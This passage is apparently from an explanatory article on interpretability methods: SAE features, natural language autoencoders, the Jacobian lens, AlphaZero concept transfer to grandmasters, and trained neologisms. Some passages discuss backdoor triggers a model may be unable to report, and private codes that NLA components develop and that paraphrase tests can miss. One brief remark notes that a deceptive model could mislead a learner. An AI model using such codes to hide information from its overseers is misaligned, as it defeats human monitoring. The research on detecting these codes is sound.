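The tags need only be different enough for the model to tell them apart. In the next text, the tag that linked the cook to the lamp might link a river to a city, or the model might use a new tag. Collecting the texts in which such a vector appears would therefore not uncover a meaning for it, just as you can't tell what a coat looks like from its coat-check number. Its role is still easy to explain. A researcher could test for it by swapping the two tags on the objects and asking the model who has the map. If the answer changes from the pilot to the cook, the model is using the tags to link each person to an object.

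Moving information between words might also produce duplicates of familiar features. Suppose a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token's activation to the current one:

tᵢ′ = tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁.

A concept with direction v would then also appear as Av, one token later. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. An echo of a feature for insults would fire on whatever word followed an insult, often "and" or "the", so a description based on those words would fail. Looking one token back would show what the feature responds to. Finding a single matrix that turns many known features into unexplained ones would be strong evidence for echoes in general. Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as conjectural, and their argument for echoes assumes an idealized setting.

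### Effects on the next word and on confidence

The feature for words about reputation that Paulo and colleagues found could be understood only from its effect on the output. Sun and colleagues found a class of such features in a late layer of Gemma 2 2B. Each one raises or lowers the probability of many tokens that begin with the same letter. For one of them, 98 of the 100 most affected tokens began with R. The examples that activate this feature would again be a poor guide to what it does, but multiplying its direction by the model's final weights, which turn an activation into a score for every token, immediately shows which tokens it affects.

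Even a list of favored tokens can mislead if the feature affects the model's confidence rather than its choice of words. Another group of features in the same model lies in directions that those final weights map to nearly zero. The tokens these features seem to promote are mostly odd ones that rarely occurred in training. But when Sun and colleagues removed some of these features, the model's uncertainty about the next token changed much more than when they removed random ones.

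These features probably act indirectly, through the rescaling that the model applies to each activation, according to its overall size, just before the final weights. A feature that adds to the size without favoring any token shrinks all the other signals, which makes the model less certain. When the researchers held the rescaling fixed, one such pair of features lost most of its effect on uncertainty. Someone who steered with one of these features and looked only for new words in the output could easily conclude that it did nothing.

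### Weak descriptions and uninformative examples

A feature may also have an ordinary description that the describing model failed to find. The simplest check is to try a more capable model, but this will not help much if the examples lack the necessary contrast. If every example comes from the fortieth character of a line of legal text, almost any reader will think "legal text" is a good description.

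Gurnee and colleagues had this difficulty before they found the curve. They saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but they could not tell how the features differed by reading the strongest examples. The features became clear only when the researchers removed the line breaks from varied prose and inserted new ones at fixed widths, from 15 to 150 characters. They could then plot each feature's activity against the character count while the subject matter varied.

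Their first attempts, which did not use features, had also gone badly. They had trained probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, and had not expected the line width to appear only at the line breaks. The features were confusing but helped them work out where to look. A feature with a poor description is therefore worth keeping and testing on controlled text, especially if several other features have the same vague label.

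### The cases that remain unsolved

In every case researchers have solved, people already had the concepts they needed. Mathematicians had used sines and powers modulo a prime for centuries, and anyone can count the characters in a line. Researchers made progress by applying some mathematics or changing what they treated as one unit, and never needed a new human faculty. An ordinary explanation is therefore the best first guess for the next feature that looks opaque.

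But these are the cases that were solved, so they cannot show that every case can be. They were also unusually favorable. Nanda and colleagues could list all 12,769 possible inputs to their network, and the analysis still took a lot of manual work. Gurnee and colleagues could calculate the true character count for any text. They warn that their approach becomes difficult when nobody knows which quantity to look for, which would be the case with a concept that people lack.

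Researchers who have reported on the features they did not explain had many of them. Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the constantly active features, and they suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures. Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups of features in GPT-2 by a measure of irreducibility, and the weekdays came ninth. They do not know whether other high-scoring groups have meanings that they failed to recognize. None of these unexplained features is known to represent a concept that people have no words for. Researchers may be able to explain some of them with the right unit or the right test texts, but we cannot tell from past successes how many.

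Even if an SAE feature clearly affects the output and every attempt to describe it fails, it may not be a concept that people lack. The SAE's assumptions may instead be wrong for that part of the model, in which case the feature is an arbitrary slice of something else. Either way, description scores would be low and steering would have real effects, and current tools cannot reliably distinguish the two cases.

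Researchers can get evidence that a theory of features is wrong by finding a better one. For example, moving a point around a model's circle of weekdays changed the model's answers in a way that a single direction could not explain, which was evidence against the idea that every feature is one direction. Failing to find a better unit of analysis does not confirm in the same way that a feature is a concept people have no words for.

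## Measuring how much of a model's internal state can be put into words

Checking features one at a time cannot show how much of a model's activity consists of concepts without words. Two methods from 2026 measure how much of an activation they can capture in words, but what they miss includes a lot of information that people can easily name, so neither method measures what people lack words for. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns a whole activation into a passage of text and then rebuilds the activation from that text alone, and the share it fails to rebuild is what it misses. The Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, and a short list of such words never accounts for more than a tenth of an activation's variance.

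### How a natural language autoencoder works

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for three of Anthropic's Claude models. Each NLA consists of a verbalizer and a reconstructor, both adapted copies of the model under study.

The verbalizer's prompt contains an instruction to describe a vector. At one position in the prompt, the researchers replace the numbers that would normally represent a token with the activation they want to describe. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages about that activation. The reconstructor receives only those passages. It contains the model's layers up to the one the activation came from, followed by a learned step that converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the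 original activation.

Unmodified copies could not do this. The verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never been trained on input with an activation in place of a token. The team therefore began by training both copies on summaries. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each one by listing what a language model would most need to keep track of to predict the next words. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. Claude saw the text but not the activation, so the summaries were educated guesses about what the activation contained.

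After the warm start, the two copies trained together. The verbalizer wrote descriptions and received a higher reward the closer the reconstructor came to the original activation, whether or not the descriptions were true. The reconstructor adjusted its weights to reduce its error. A penalty kept the verbalizer close to the writing style it had learned from the summaries.

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures how well the round trip works:

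FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖².

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation, and E is the average over many activations. The top of the fraction is the NLA's squared error, and the bottom is the squared error from always guessing the average activation. If the top is 0.3 and the bottom is 1, the FVE is 0.7.

The warm start typically gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. People may still have words for some or all of the remaining 20 to 40 percent.

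### Why the missing share is not a measure of alien content

Suppose the variance in a model's activations has three independent sources: the subject of the text (70 percent), the number of characters since the last line break (20 percent), and random noise (10 percent). A description that conveys the subject perfectly but omits the character count has a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.7. It misses only noise and a count that people can easily put into words. If the 20 percent came instead from a concept people have no words for, the FVE would still be 0.7.

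Real NLAs miss part of an activation for several ordinary reasons. Their descriptions are under 500 tokens, while the activations come from longer contexts. The reconstructor is also imperfect. The phrase "42 characters into the line" only helps if the reconstructor has learned exactly where 42 lies on the model's curve of character counts. Some of the variance may also have no effect on what the model does, but it still counts toward FVE.

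The missing share also depends on how long the NLA trains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that a day and a half of joint training on Google's Gemma 3 27B raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The missing share fell from 62 to 29 percent, although Gemma itself had not changed. The FVE was still rising with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so its final value partly depends on when the team stopped training.

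Verbalizers also leave out things they could have stated. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small NLAs on invented stories and marketplace scenes. Dingeto generated each text by filling in a template, and so knew the true content of every activation. In the marketplace scenes, a probe could recover some facts 55 to 72 percent of the time, but the verbalizers stated them correctly only 15 to 26 percent of the time. These simple facts can be stated in ordinary words, so a lack of words cannot explain the omissions.

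A different method of reading activations can put into words some of what earlier methods miss. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rebuild the source text from an activation, then had a separate model answer questions about the rebuilt text. This recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of a text's gist and up to 9.3 points more of its details than the strongest earlier method they tested.

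Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information in activations is "unverbalizable", meaning that the model cannot examine it or express it in language. They call this speculative and say it is unclear how far it limits NLAs. Their example is a model with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off. The model might be unable to state the trigger even though other methods can detect it.

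On one of their classification tasks, joint training improved the Opus 4.6 NLA's score only from 83 to 86 percent. The team suggests that the relevant information may not have been in the activation, that the test may have been noisy, or that the information might have been hard for even a perfect verbalizer to express. We can't tell from the score alone which of these explains the small gain.

### Why the recovered share is not all plain meaning

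A description can help the reconstructor recover the right activation without being true or even readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers eventually produced garbled text while the FVE kept rising. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) distinguishes identifying an activation from describing it. Similarly, a street address lets a courier find a building without indicating whether it is a bank or a bakery.

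The finished NLAs write fluent English, but many of their specific claims are false. When the Opus 4.6 NLA described activations from a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details. Deleting true claims from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use as a check on any single claim.

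Some descriptions do capture content that the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description and changed related words to match. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". The researchers acknowledge that the change may simply have made "mouse" more likely in general.

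Descriptions also sometimes quote the input. The reconstructor began as a copy of the model's own layers, so it may respond to the quoted words much as the model did. If a passage makes the model compute something that people have no words for, quoting the passage might make the reconstructor compute it too. The concept would then count toward the FVE, even though people reading the description would learn nothing about it.

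The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which words carry information unrelated to their usual meaning. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order. But these tests could miss a code made of false statements. If the reconstructor treats "the lamp is red" as meaning that the seller is angry, a French translation might work just as well.

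Dingeto found codes of this kind in all five standard training runs on the invented texts, where the reconstructions depended on particular false statements. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's output, the share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent, while true statements still had their effect. Replacing the reconstructor is a better test for private codes than paraphrasing, because an independent reconstructor has had no chance to learn the code.

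Dingeto tested a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by replacing specific claims in its descriptions with false ones. This had a detectable effect on the reconstruction for only about 2 percent of 1,517 claims, though the true share is probably higher because the test was not very sensitive. The reconstruction stayed accurate when Dingeto paraphrased the description but got much worse when he masked the words that carried the content, so it seems to have depended on the gist. Many of the specific facts were probably missing from the activation, since a probe recovered them only about a third as accurately as the gist.

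Researchers in an independent robustness study on the same Qwen model tested how much it matters whether the warm-start summaries are true. They trained one NLA on normal summaries and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements.

| Warm-start summaries | FVE after the warm start | FVE after joint training | Accurate claims after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
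| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, although more than 99 percent of the second one's claims were inaccurate. One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA that the researchers trained to write only the final passage, about that last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. Joint training also made the normal NLA less accurate than it had been after the warm start, when 21 percent of its claims were accurate.

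Joint training did remove text that carried no information. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary, the verbalizer stopped writing it within 100 training steps. The study used one small model and less training data than Anthropic did. The Opus 4.6 NLA is far more accurate, and about 64 percent of its claims about themes were correct. But its FVE was 0.61, lower than either Qwen NLA's, so FVE is a poor measure of how much of a description is true.

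An NLA can still suggest what an unexplained feature might mean. The verbalizer describes a whole activation, so its text doesn't show which part of the activation led to which phrase. But a researcher could remove the feature from the activations at several neighboring tokens and look for a phrase that disappears from the description each time. Checking several tokens helps because true claims tend to recur from token to token more often than false ones. Any phrase found this way would still need the same tests as any other description. If no phrase disappears, the verbalizer may have left the feature out of its original descriptions.

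### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens starts from what the model is likely to say. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built it to find the parts of an activation that the model could readily put into words. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much each number in the model's last layer would change if one slightly raised each number in an earlier layer. The lens averages these tables:

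J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

In this formula, h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's activation at position t′, which is either t or a later position. E is the average over many positions in a thousand prompts.

Averaging matters because a single context would be misleading. Suppose a direction stands for spiders. Raising it makes "eight" more likely in a question about legs and "dusty" more likely in a story about an old attic. Over a thousand prompts, these context-specific effects mostly average out, leaving a general tendency to mention spiders where the context allows it.

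To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this average table and then apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Here "norm" is the final rescaling, W_U is the final weights, and "softmax" turns the resulting token scores into probabilities, giving a ranked list of tokens. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the list at intermediate layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

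Each token has a direction of this kind, called its lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions in an activation, so a weighted sum of enough lens vectors could match practically any activation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore allow only a few lens vectors in each sum, usually no more than 25, and only positive weights. The word-linked part of an activation is the sum that comes closest to it within these limits.

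The size of the word-linked part depends on how many words one allows. Suppose the lens vector for "rain" is (1, 0), the one for "music" is (0, 1), and the activation is (3, 4). With one word, the best choice is 4 times "music", which captures 16 of the activation's squared length of 25, or 64 percent. With two words, 3 times "rain" plus 4 times "music" equals the activation exactly.

In the Claude models, the word-linked part never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions would capture. A short list of single tokens therefore leaves out most of an activation, but a longer list or a richer vocabulary might capture more. When the team used short phrases instead of single tokens on Claude Haiku 4.5, they explained 31 percent of the variance on average. They had rescaled the activations first, so the two percentages are not directly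 comparable.

### A small part with a large effect

Even when a concept has an everyday name, most of the model's vector for it lies outside the word-linked part. To get a vector for a concept, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to "Tell me about" it, recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then used up to 16 lens vectors to find the word-linked part of each vector, which contained a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance.

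To see what that small part does, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. While the model processed the text, they replaced its choice with another item in the category, for example soccer with rugby. They first made the swap with the pure lens vectors for the two words, then with only the word-linked part of the concept vectors, and then with only the rest of the concept vectors. They scaled every change to the same size.

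| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new item reached the model's top five outputs |
|---|---|
| Pure lens vectors | 88% |
| Word-linked part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Rest of the concept vectors | 5% |

So a small part of the vector has most of the effect on what the model reports, which is partly expected because the lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's output. The team also tested questions that the model could answer only by working out an unstated fact, such as which country a prompt was about. Swapping the word-linked part of that fact's vector changed the answer to match the swapped-in fact in 61 percent of trials, and swapping the rest did so in 28 percent. When the researchers held the word-linked part fixed, the 28 percent fell to 6 percent, so most of the effect of the rest had passed through the word-linked part.

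Every concept in the test had a name, because the researchers had to put it in the prompt, so these results don't show that the other 93 percent of a concept vector consists of concepts without names. The 93 percent is part of the model's representation of things like soccer, and may include facts about the game or information about the grammar of the coming reply. To learn whether a small word-linked part is a sign of anything unusual, researchers would have to compare named concepts with concepts known to have no name. If both had a word-linked part of about 6 percent, researchers could not use the measure to tell them apart.

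The lens also gives unhelpful readouts for many features that people can describe. When Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues applied it to SAE features, at most about 15 percent of the features in any layer lined up closely with a few words, not counting features that mainly produce the next token. Among those that did not line up, one fires on the variable in a loop that counts down and another fires on the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, but their readouts contained only unrelated words. So a researcher who gets a meaningless readout for an unexplained feature learns very little about whether people could name it.

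### Unspoken, unreportable and unnameable

These results are easy to misread because information can be missing from a model's words in three ways. It is unspoken if the model uses it without writing it down, unreportable if the model could not state it even when asked, and unnameable if no human description conveys it. The first two depend on what the model does, while the third depends on people and their languages.

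The model's answer to the question about legs leaves out the spider, although both the model and people have a word for it. Much of what a model computes on the way to an answer can probably also be put into words but is left out, so finding unmentioned content is not evidence of an unfamiliar concept.

Information can also be missing from the lens and still be reportable. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue a passage with lines of a fixed width. The model broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens readouts. Swapping the lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the readouts and the model answered "46". The same swap now changed the answer to "65". The model was tracking the line length in both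 cases, but put it into a word-linked form only when asked about it.

The same happened with verb tense. The word "past" did not appear in the readouts while the model continued a passage in the past tense, but it did appear when the researchers asked when the events took place. A model may therefore be able to report information even when the readout is empty or irrelevant.

A model might be unable to report a backdoor trigger even if the trigger is an ordinary phrase such as "the blue door", which people could easily name once they found it. A model may also be able to report a concept that has no single token, since it can use a phrase, or sometimes explain a word that researchers have newly trained it to use.

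If a model has a concept that people have no words for, it could still show up in these tools' output. The lens might show it as a list of words with no obvious connection, or an NLA might describe it as the nearest familiar idea.

### Readouts that nobody could interpret

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues could not make sense of some of the word lists they read out. In roughly the first third of a model's layers, most readouts are noisy and uninterpretable. Later readouts usually make sense, but at some positions and layers the top words are still puzzling. The team leaves open whether the averaging produced noise, the concept has no single-token name, or the readout shows real content that the researchers failed to recognize. They have not studied how often each of these occurs.

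Only content that a reader doesn't recognize would suggest a concept that people lack, and even then someone with different expertise might know the concept. The lack of a single-token name is a much weaker sign, because many ordinary words and phrases take more than one token. In the lens, "photosynthesis" appears as the fragment "phot", and "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that a reader has to put together.

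*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) extends the lens to names longer than one token. Its method, Concept Lens, takes tokens from the lens readout as possible first tokens and has the model complete them into phrases that fit the text. It then computes a direction for each phrase from the model's activations and ranks the phrases by how well their directions match the activation being studied. For a prompt describing an object whose gravity traps light, the original lens ranked "black" eighth, while Concept Lens ranked "black hole" first.

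The team tested this with five open models on 2,400 prompts, each hinting at a concept with a longer name. The right phrase reached the top ten for 36.6 percent of prompts on average, or 54.5 percent when they started from a different version of the lens. When they added the right phrase to the list of candidates themselves, it reached the top ten for 80 to 99 percent of prompts, depending on the model and lens. So in many of the failures, the activation matched the phrase, but the method hadn't proposed it as a candidate.

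A puzzling readout may therefore become clear once someone thinks of the right phrase. But Gong and colleagues tested only concepts that already had names. For a concept without a name, their method would still rank one of the candidate phrases first. A high rank shows that a phrase fits better than the other candidates, but the phrase may still miss some of what the activation contains.

### A comparison that would isolate concepts without words

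The most useful comparison would be between two NLAs trained on the same activations, with equally long texts and the same amount of training. One would have to write accurate, readable English, and the other could use any sequence of tokens. The difference between their FVEs would show how much requiring readable text lowers the FVE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not run this comparison, though the garbled text in their early experiments suggests that an unreadable code can form without anyone designing it.

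Suppose that with 500 tokens, the readable NLA reaches an FVE of 0.70 and the unreadable one reaches 0.82. With 2,000 tokens, they reach 0.80 and 0.84. The extra length reduces the gap from 0.12 to 0.04. Much of the original gap therefore came from things that can be said in English but take many tokens. The 0.16 that neither NLA recovers isn't evidence about the limits of words, because the unreadable code didn't convey it either.

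Interpreting the remaining 0.04 would require two controls. The readable NLA might be using a private code, so the researchers should also score its descriptions with an independent reconstructor. A code will also often be more precise than English, even for familiar content, because it can give the exact position on a curve where a sentence gives only a rough one. The researchers could estimate this effect by measuring how much information each NLA loses about structures that people understand, such as weekdays and character counts.

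If the readable NLA lost far more of some other structure, and removing that structure changed the model's output more than removing matched controls did, the structure would be a good candidate for a concept without words. It might still have an ordinary explanation that the verbalizer failed to find, so researchers would need to look for one and then try to teach the concept to people. The comparison could also miss alien concepts, because the gap would not reflect a concept that neither NLA conveys, or one that the readable NLA rebuilds by quoting the passage that evokes it.

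## Teaching the concept to people, or giving it a new word

A concept is not alien if people can learn to use it. Trying to teach it to people is therefore the most direct test for a feature that passes every other check and still has no description, although a failed attempt proves little.

The main evidence that people can be taught such concepts comes from chess. A group at Google DeepMind has tried a different approach with language models, giving the model a new word for a concept and then asking it what the word means.

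### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues posted their study of AlphaZero in 2023 and published it in a journal as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. In any position, the search selects one line of play and rejects others. The team assumed that the selected line usually contains more of some concept, such as active pieces, than a rejected line does.

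They recorded the network's activations along both lines and looked for a vector v that satisfied

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t.

Here zₜ⁺ is the activation after t moves of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ is the activation after t moves of the rejected one. Among the vectors that met this condition, the team favored those with few nonzero entries. They reversed the inequality to find concepts that AlphaZero avoids. This step uses no human labels. To favor advanced concepts, they used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves.

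Most of the resulting vectors were of little use, so the team filtered them in two ways. The first filter tested whether another AI system could learn the concept. For each vector, the researchers collected other positions where it separated the preferred line from a rejected one. As the student, they used an early snapshot of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the vectors. For the concepts that the paper illustrates, the student learned as much from 50 passes through a small set of positions as it would have from 10,000 to 250,000 steps of AlphaZero's normal training.

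The second filter tested for novelty. The team ran AlphaZero's own games and grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the main directions in each set of activations. They kept a concept if directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector more accurately than an equal number of directions from the human games, whatever that number was. This removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both.

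"Novel" here means that the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than it fits recorded human games. A grandmaster might understand an idea that rarely appears in recorded games, so a concept can pass this test even if someone already had it.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. They first tried to solve puzzles without help. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but no verbal explanation and no indication of which puzzles shared a concept. Finally, they tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

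| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's moves | Solved afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) to solving 24 of 51 (47 percent). Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

One concept, on which a grandmaster improved from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4, shows why the team could not just explain the ideas in words. In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to put White's bishop on e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first played it to g5, where it provokes a pawn move from Black, and then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakens the position of Black's king, so the detour helps White even though it looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, White can give up the queen and still have the better game, whereas without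 the pawn move White would be losing. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice next to White's own king.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They say this description may be incomplete and that what the two puzzles have in common may not be obvious. Players already knew the separate ideas, but the way AlphaZero combined them was unfamiliar. If the grandmaster did learn the concept, it is a good example of one that people can learn from cases before anyone can state it well.

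But the scores don't show that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. Seeing AlphaZero's moves may have prompted them to look for stranger moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players at this level already look for moves that are not obvious. They trained the AI student on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control, but they describe no similar control for the grandmasters. The missing control matters more because training the student on a concept's positions also improved its play in random positions, so those positions taught it more than the concept.

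The sample is also very small. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so the experiment did not test whether a second person could learn the same one. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But each concept's score can only change by a whole number of puzzles, and the 13 concepts produced 8 rises, 3 ties and 2 falls, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. The standard error across concepts therefore cannot be much below 0.32, which puts the average gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. That still suggests a real improvement, but the evidence is much weaker than the published standard error implies. Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say that firm statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

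Chess is also an unusually good subject for this kind of teaching. The concepts imply particular moves, so a learner's answer is easy to score, and the learners had spent their lives studying the game. A feature in a language model may not imply any particular action, and it may be unclear who the relevant experts are.

Another chess study, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025), examined the concepts in a network without trying to teach them to people. The network has 270 million parameters and plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy, but this fell to between 50 and 65 percent in deeper layers. The paper loosely describes this as a drift toward "alien representations". The deeper layers may contain concepts that people could learn,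 or may encode familiar ones in a form that is harder to read.

### A teaching test for a language model

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose a similar test for language models. A person studies a machine concept, then predicts whether it applies to new examples. The researchers compare these predictions with the model's behavior. The concept can be as familiar as whether the model will refuse a request or as obscure as whether neuron 1383 will fire. The paper reports no experiments.

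Kim and colleagues want the model itself to teach people. It would work out what the learner already knows, choose examples just beyond that level, and use quizzes to find misunderstandings. They warn that models have little insight into why they behave as they do, and that a deceptive model could mislead the learner. Researchers can avoid both problems for an unexplained feature by teaching directly from recorded activations.

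Suppose a feature fires on some passages from recipes, contracts and game rules, and nobody can say which passages or why. Volunteers could study 60 passages from recipes and contracts, each marked to show whether the feature fires, and then sort new passages. Half of the new passages would make the feature fire, and the other half would be near misses on the same subjects, so knowing the subject would not help. One control group would study the same passages with the marks shuffled, and another would read only the best existing description of the feature.

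| What the volunteers studied | New recipes and contracts sorted correctly | Game rules sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Passages with the true marks | 80% | 74% |
| Passages with shuffled marks | 51% | 50% |
| The best description so far | 58% | 56% |

The table has a column for game rules because people can also learn a mixture of concepts. If the feature combined one familiar concept found in recipes with another found in contracts, volunteers could learn the two separately and still score 80 percent on new recipes and contracts. They would have no reason to do well on game rules, which they had never studied. A score of 74 percent on game rules suggests that they learned something the three kinds of text share.

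The volunteers who did best could then describe what they think the feature tracks, and a new group could sort passages from that description alone. If the new group scored about 77 percent, the concept would be unnamed, because a phrase conveys it. If every description left new readers at about 58 percent, the concept would be undescribed. If the first group had scored only 52 percent after studying the true marks, the researchers could try longer training or people with other expertise, but could not conclude that the concept was alien.

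### The argument for new words

Once people can recognize a concept, they need a way to refer to it. In their paper on vocabulary, Hewitt and colleagues argue that reusing an old word risks leading people to assume that the model's concept matches theirs. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a unit that OpenAI reported in 2017. Its activity corresponded fairly well to whether a text was positive or negative. They would label its concept sentiment_M, with M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from the human concept.

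They also propose that a useful word should be neither too detailed nor too general. Nobody needs a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one particular table, because they would almost never use it. "Thing" applies to so much that it conveys very little. "Doomscroll" is fairly precise and "vibe" is vague, but both are useful enough to have caught on. By this standard, a complete account of a network's calculations is too detailed, and a record of its outputs alone is too general.

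One objection is that people can already describe new things by combining old words. Hewitt and colleagues accept that some description may be possible for any concept, though it might be long and cumbersome. They reply that people communicate badly without short words, and that short words can combine into new ones, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good reason to coin words for concepts that people could otherwise describe only at length. It is not evidence that models have concepts people can't understand, and if every concept can be described, they may have none.

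Hewitt and colleagues tested the idea by training new words for Gemma. The first replaced "ensure" in instructions such as "Ensure that the response is between 400-600 words". Gemma's answers to the test questions never met the requested length with "ensure", but many did with the new word.

The researchers used the second new word to ask for variety. They had Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9 repeatedly and calculated how likely it was to hit a randomly chosen target. Random guessing would succeed 69 percent of the time within 10 guesses and more than 99 percent within 40. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20 percent even after 100 guesses. With the new word, its guesses were much more varied and its chance of success was much higher.

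Both experiments taught Gemma about length and variety, which people already understood and had words for. The difficulty was getting Gemma to act on those words. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn a human concept through a new word, but not that people can learn a model's concept this way.

A third experiment did go in that direction. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the team trained a new word, good_M, to steer Gemma toward the answers it had scored highest. Gemma rated its answers an average of 3.8 out of 5 when asked for "extremely good_M" answers and 3.2 when asked for "extremely not good_M" answers. In the published example, the first request produced a tiramisu recipe in effusive, rich language, and the second produced a refusal. This reveals something about Gemma's standards, but people can describe the difference in ordinary words.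 The gap in scores was also modest, partly because Gemma gave most answers a 4.

### Training a word and asking the model to explain it

A follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a model can explain a new word that researchers have trained it to use. The study used a small version of Gemma 3 and a four-step procedure.

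1. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary. Its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, started as a copy of the embedding for an existing word such as "accurate" or "single".
2. They collected 700 questions and added "Give me a ~ answer" to each, with the new word in place of the "~". A stronger model wrote answers that showed the concept, for example answers one sentence long. Three answers per question gave 2,100 training examples.
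3. They adjusted only the new embedding, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, until the new word made answers of this kind more likely.
4. They asked the model what the word meant, put its explanation into the prompt in place of the word, and checked whether the answers changed in the same way.

The third step can be written as

min over e of E[L(x, y⁺, y⁻)],

where e is the new embedding, x is a prompt that contains the new word, y⁺ is an answer that shows the concept, and y⁻ is the model's usual answer. E is the average over the training examples. The loss L falls as y⁺ becomes more probable, both by itself and relative to y⁻. Because nothing else in the model changes, its answers stay exactly the same when the new word is not in the prompt.

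Hewitt and colleagues call the model's explanation a "self-verbalization" and the fourth step "plug-in evaluation". The training examples never define the word, so the model has to explain it from an embedding that appeared in training only in requests for answers. After training on wrong answers, Gemma wrote that such answers showed "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

The team scored each word or explanation by how much of the gap it closed between the model's usual answers and the training examples:

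score = (s − s_usual) / (s_training − s_usual).

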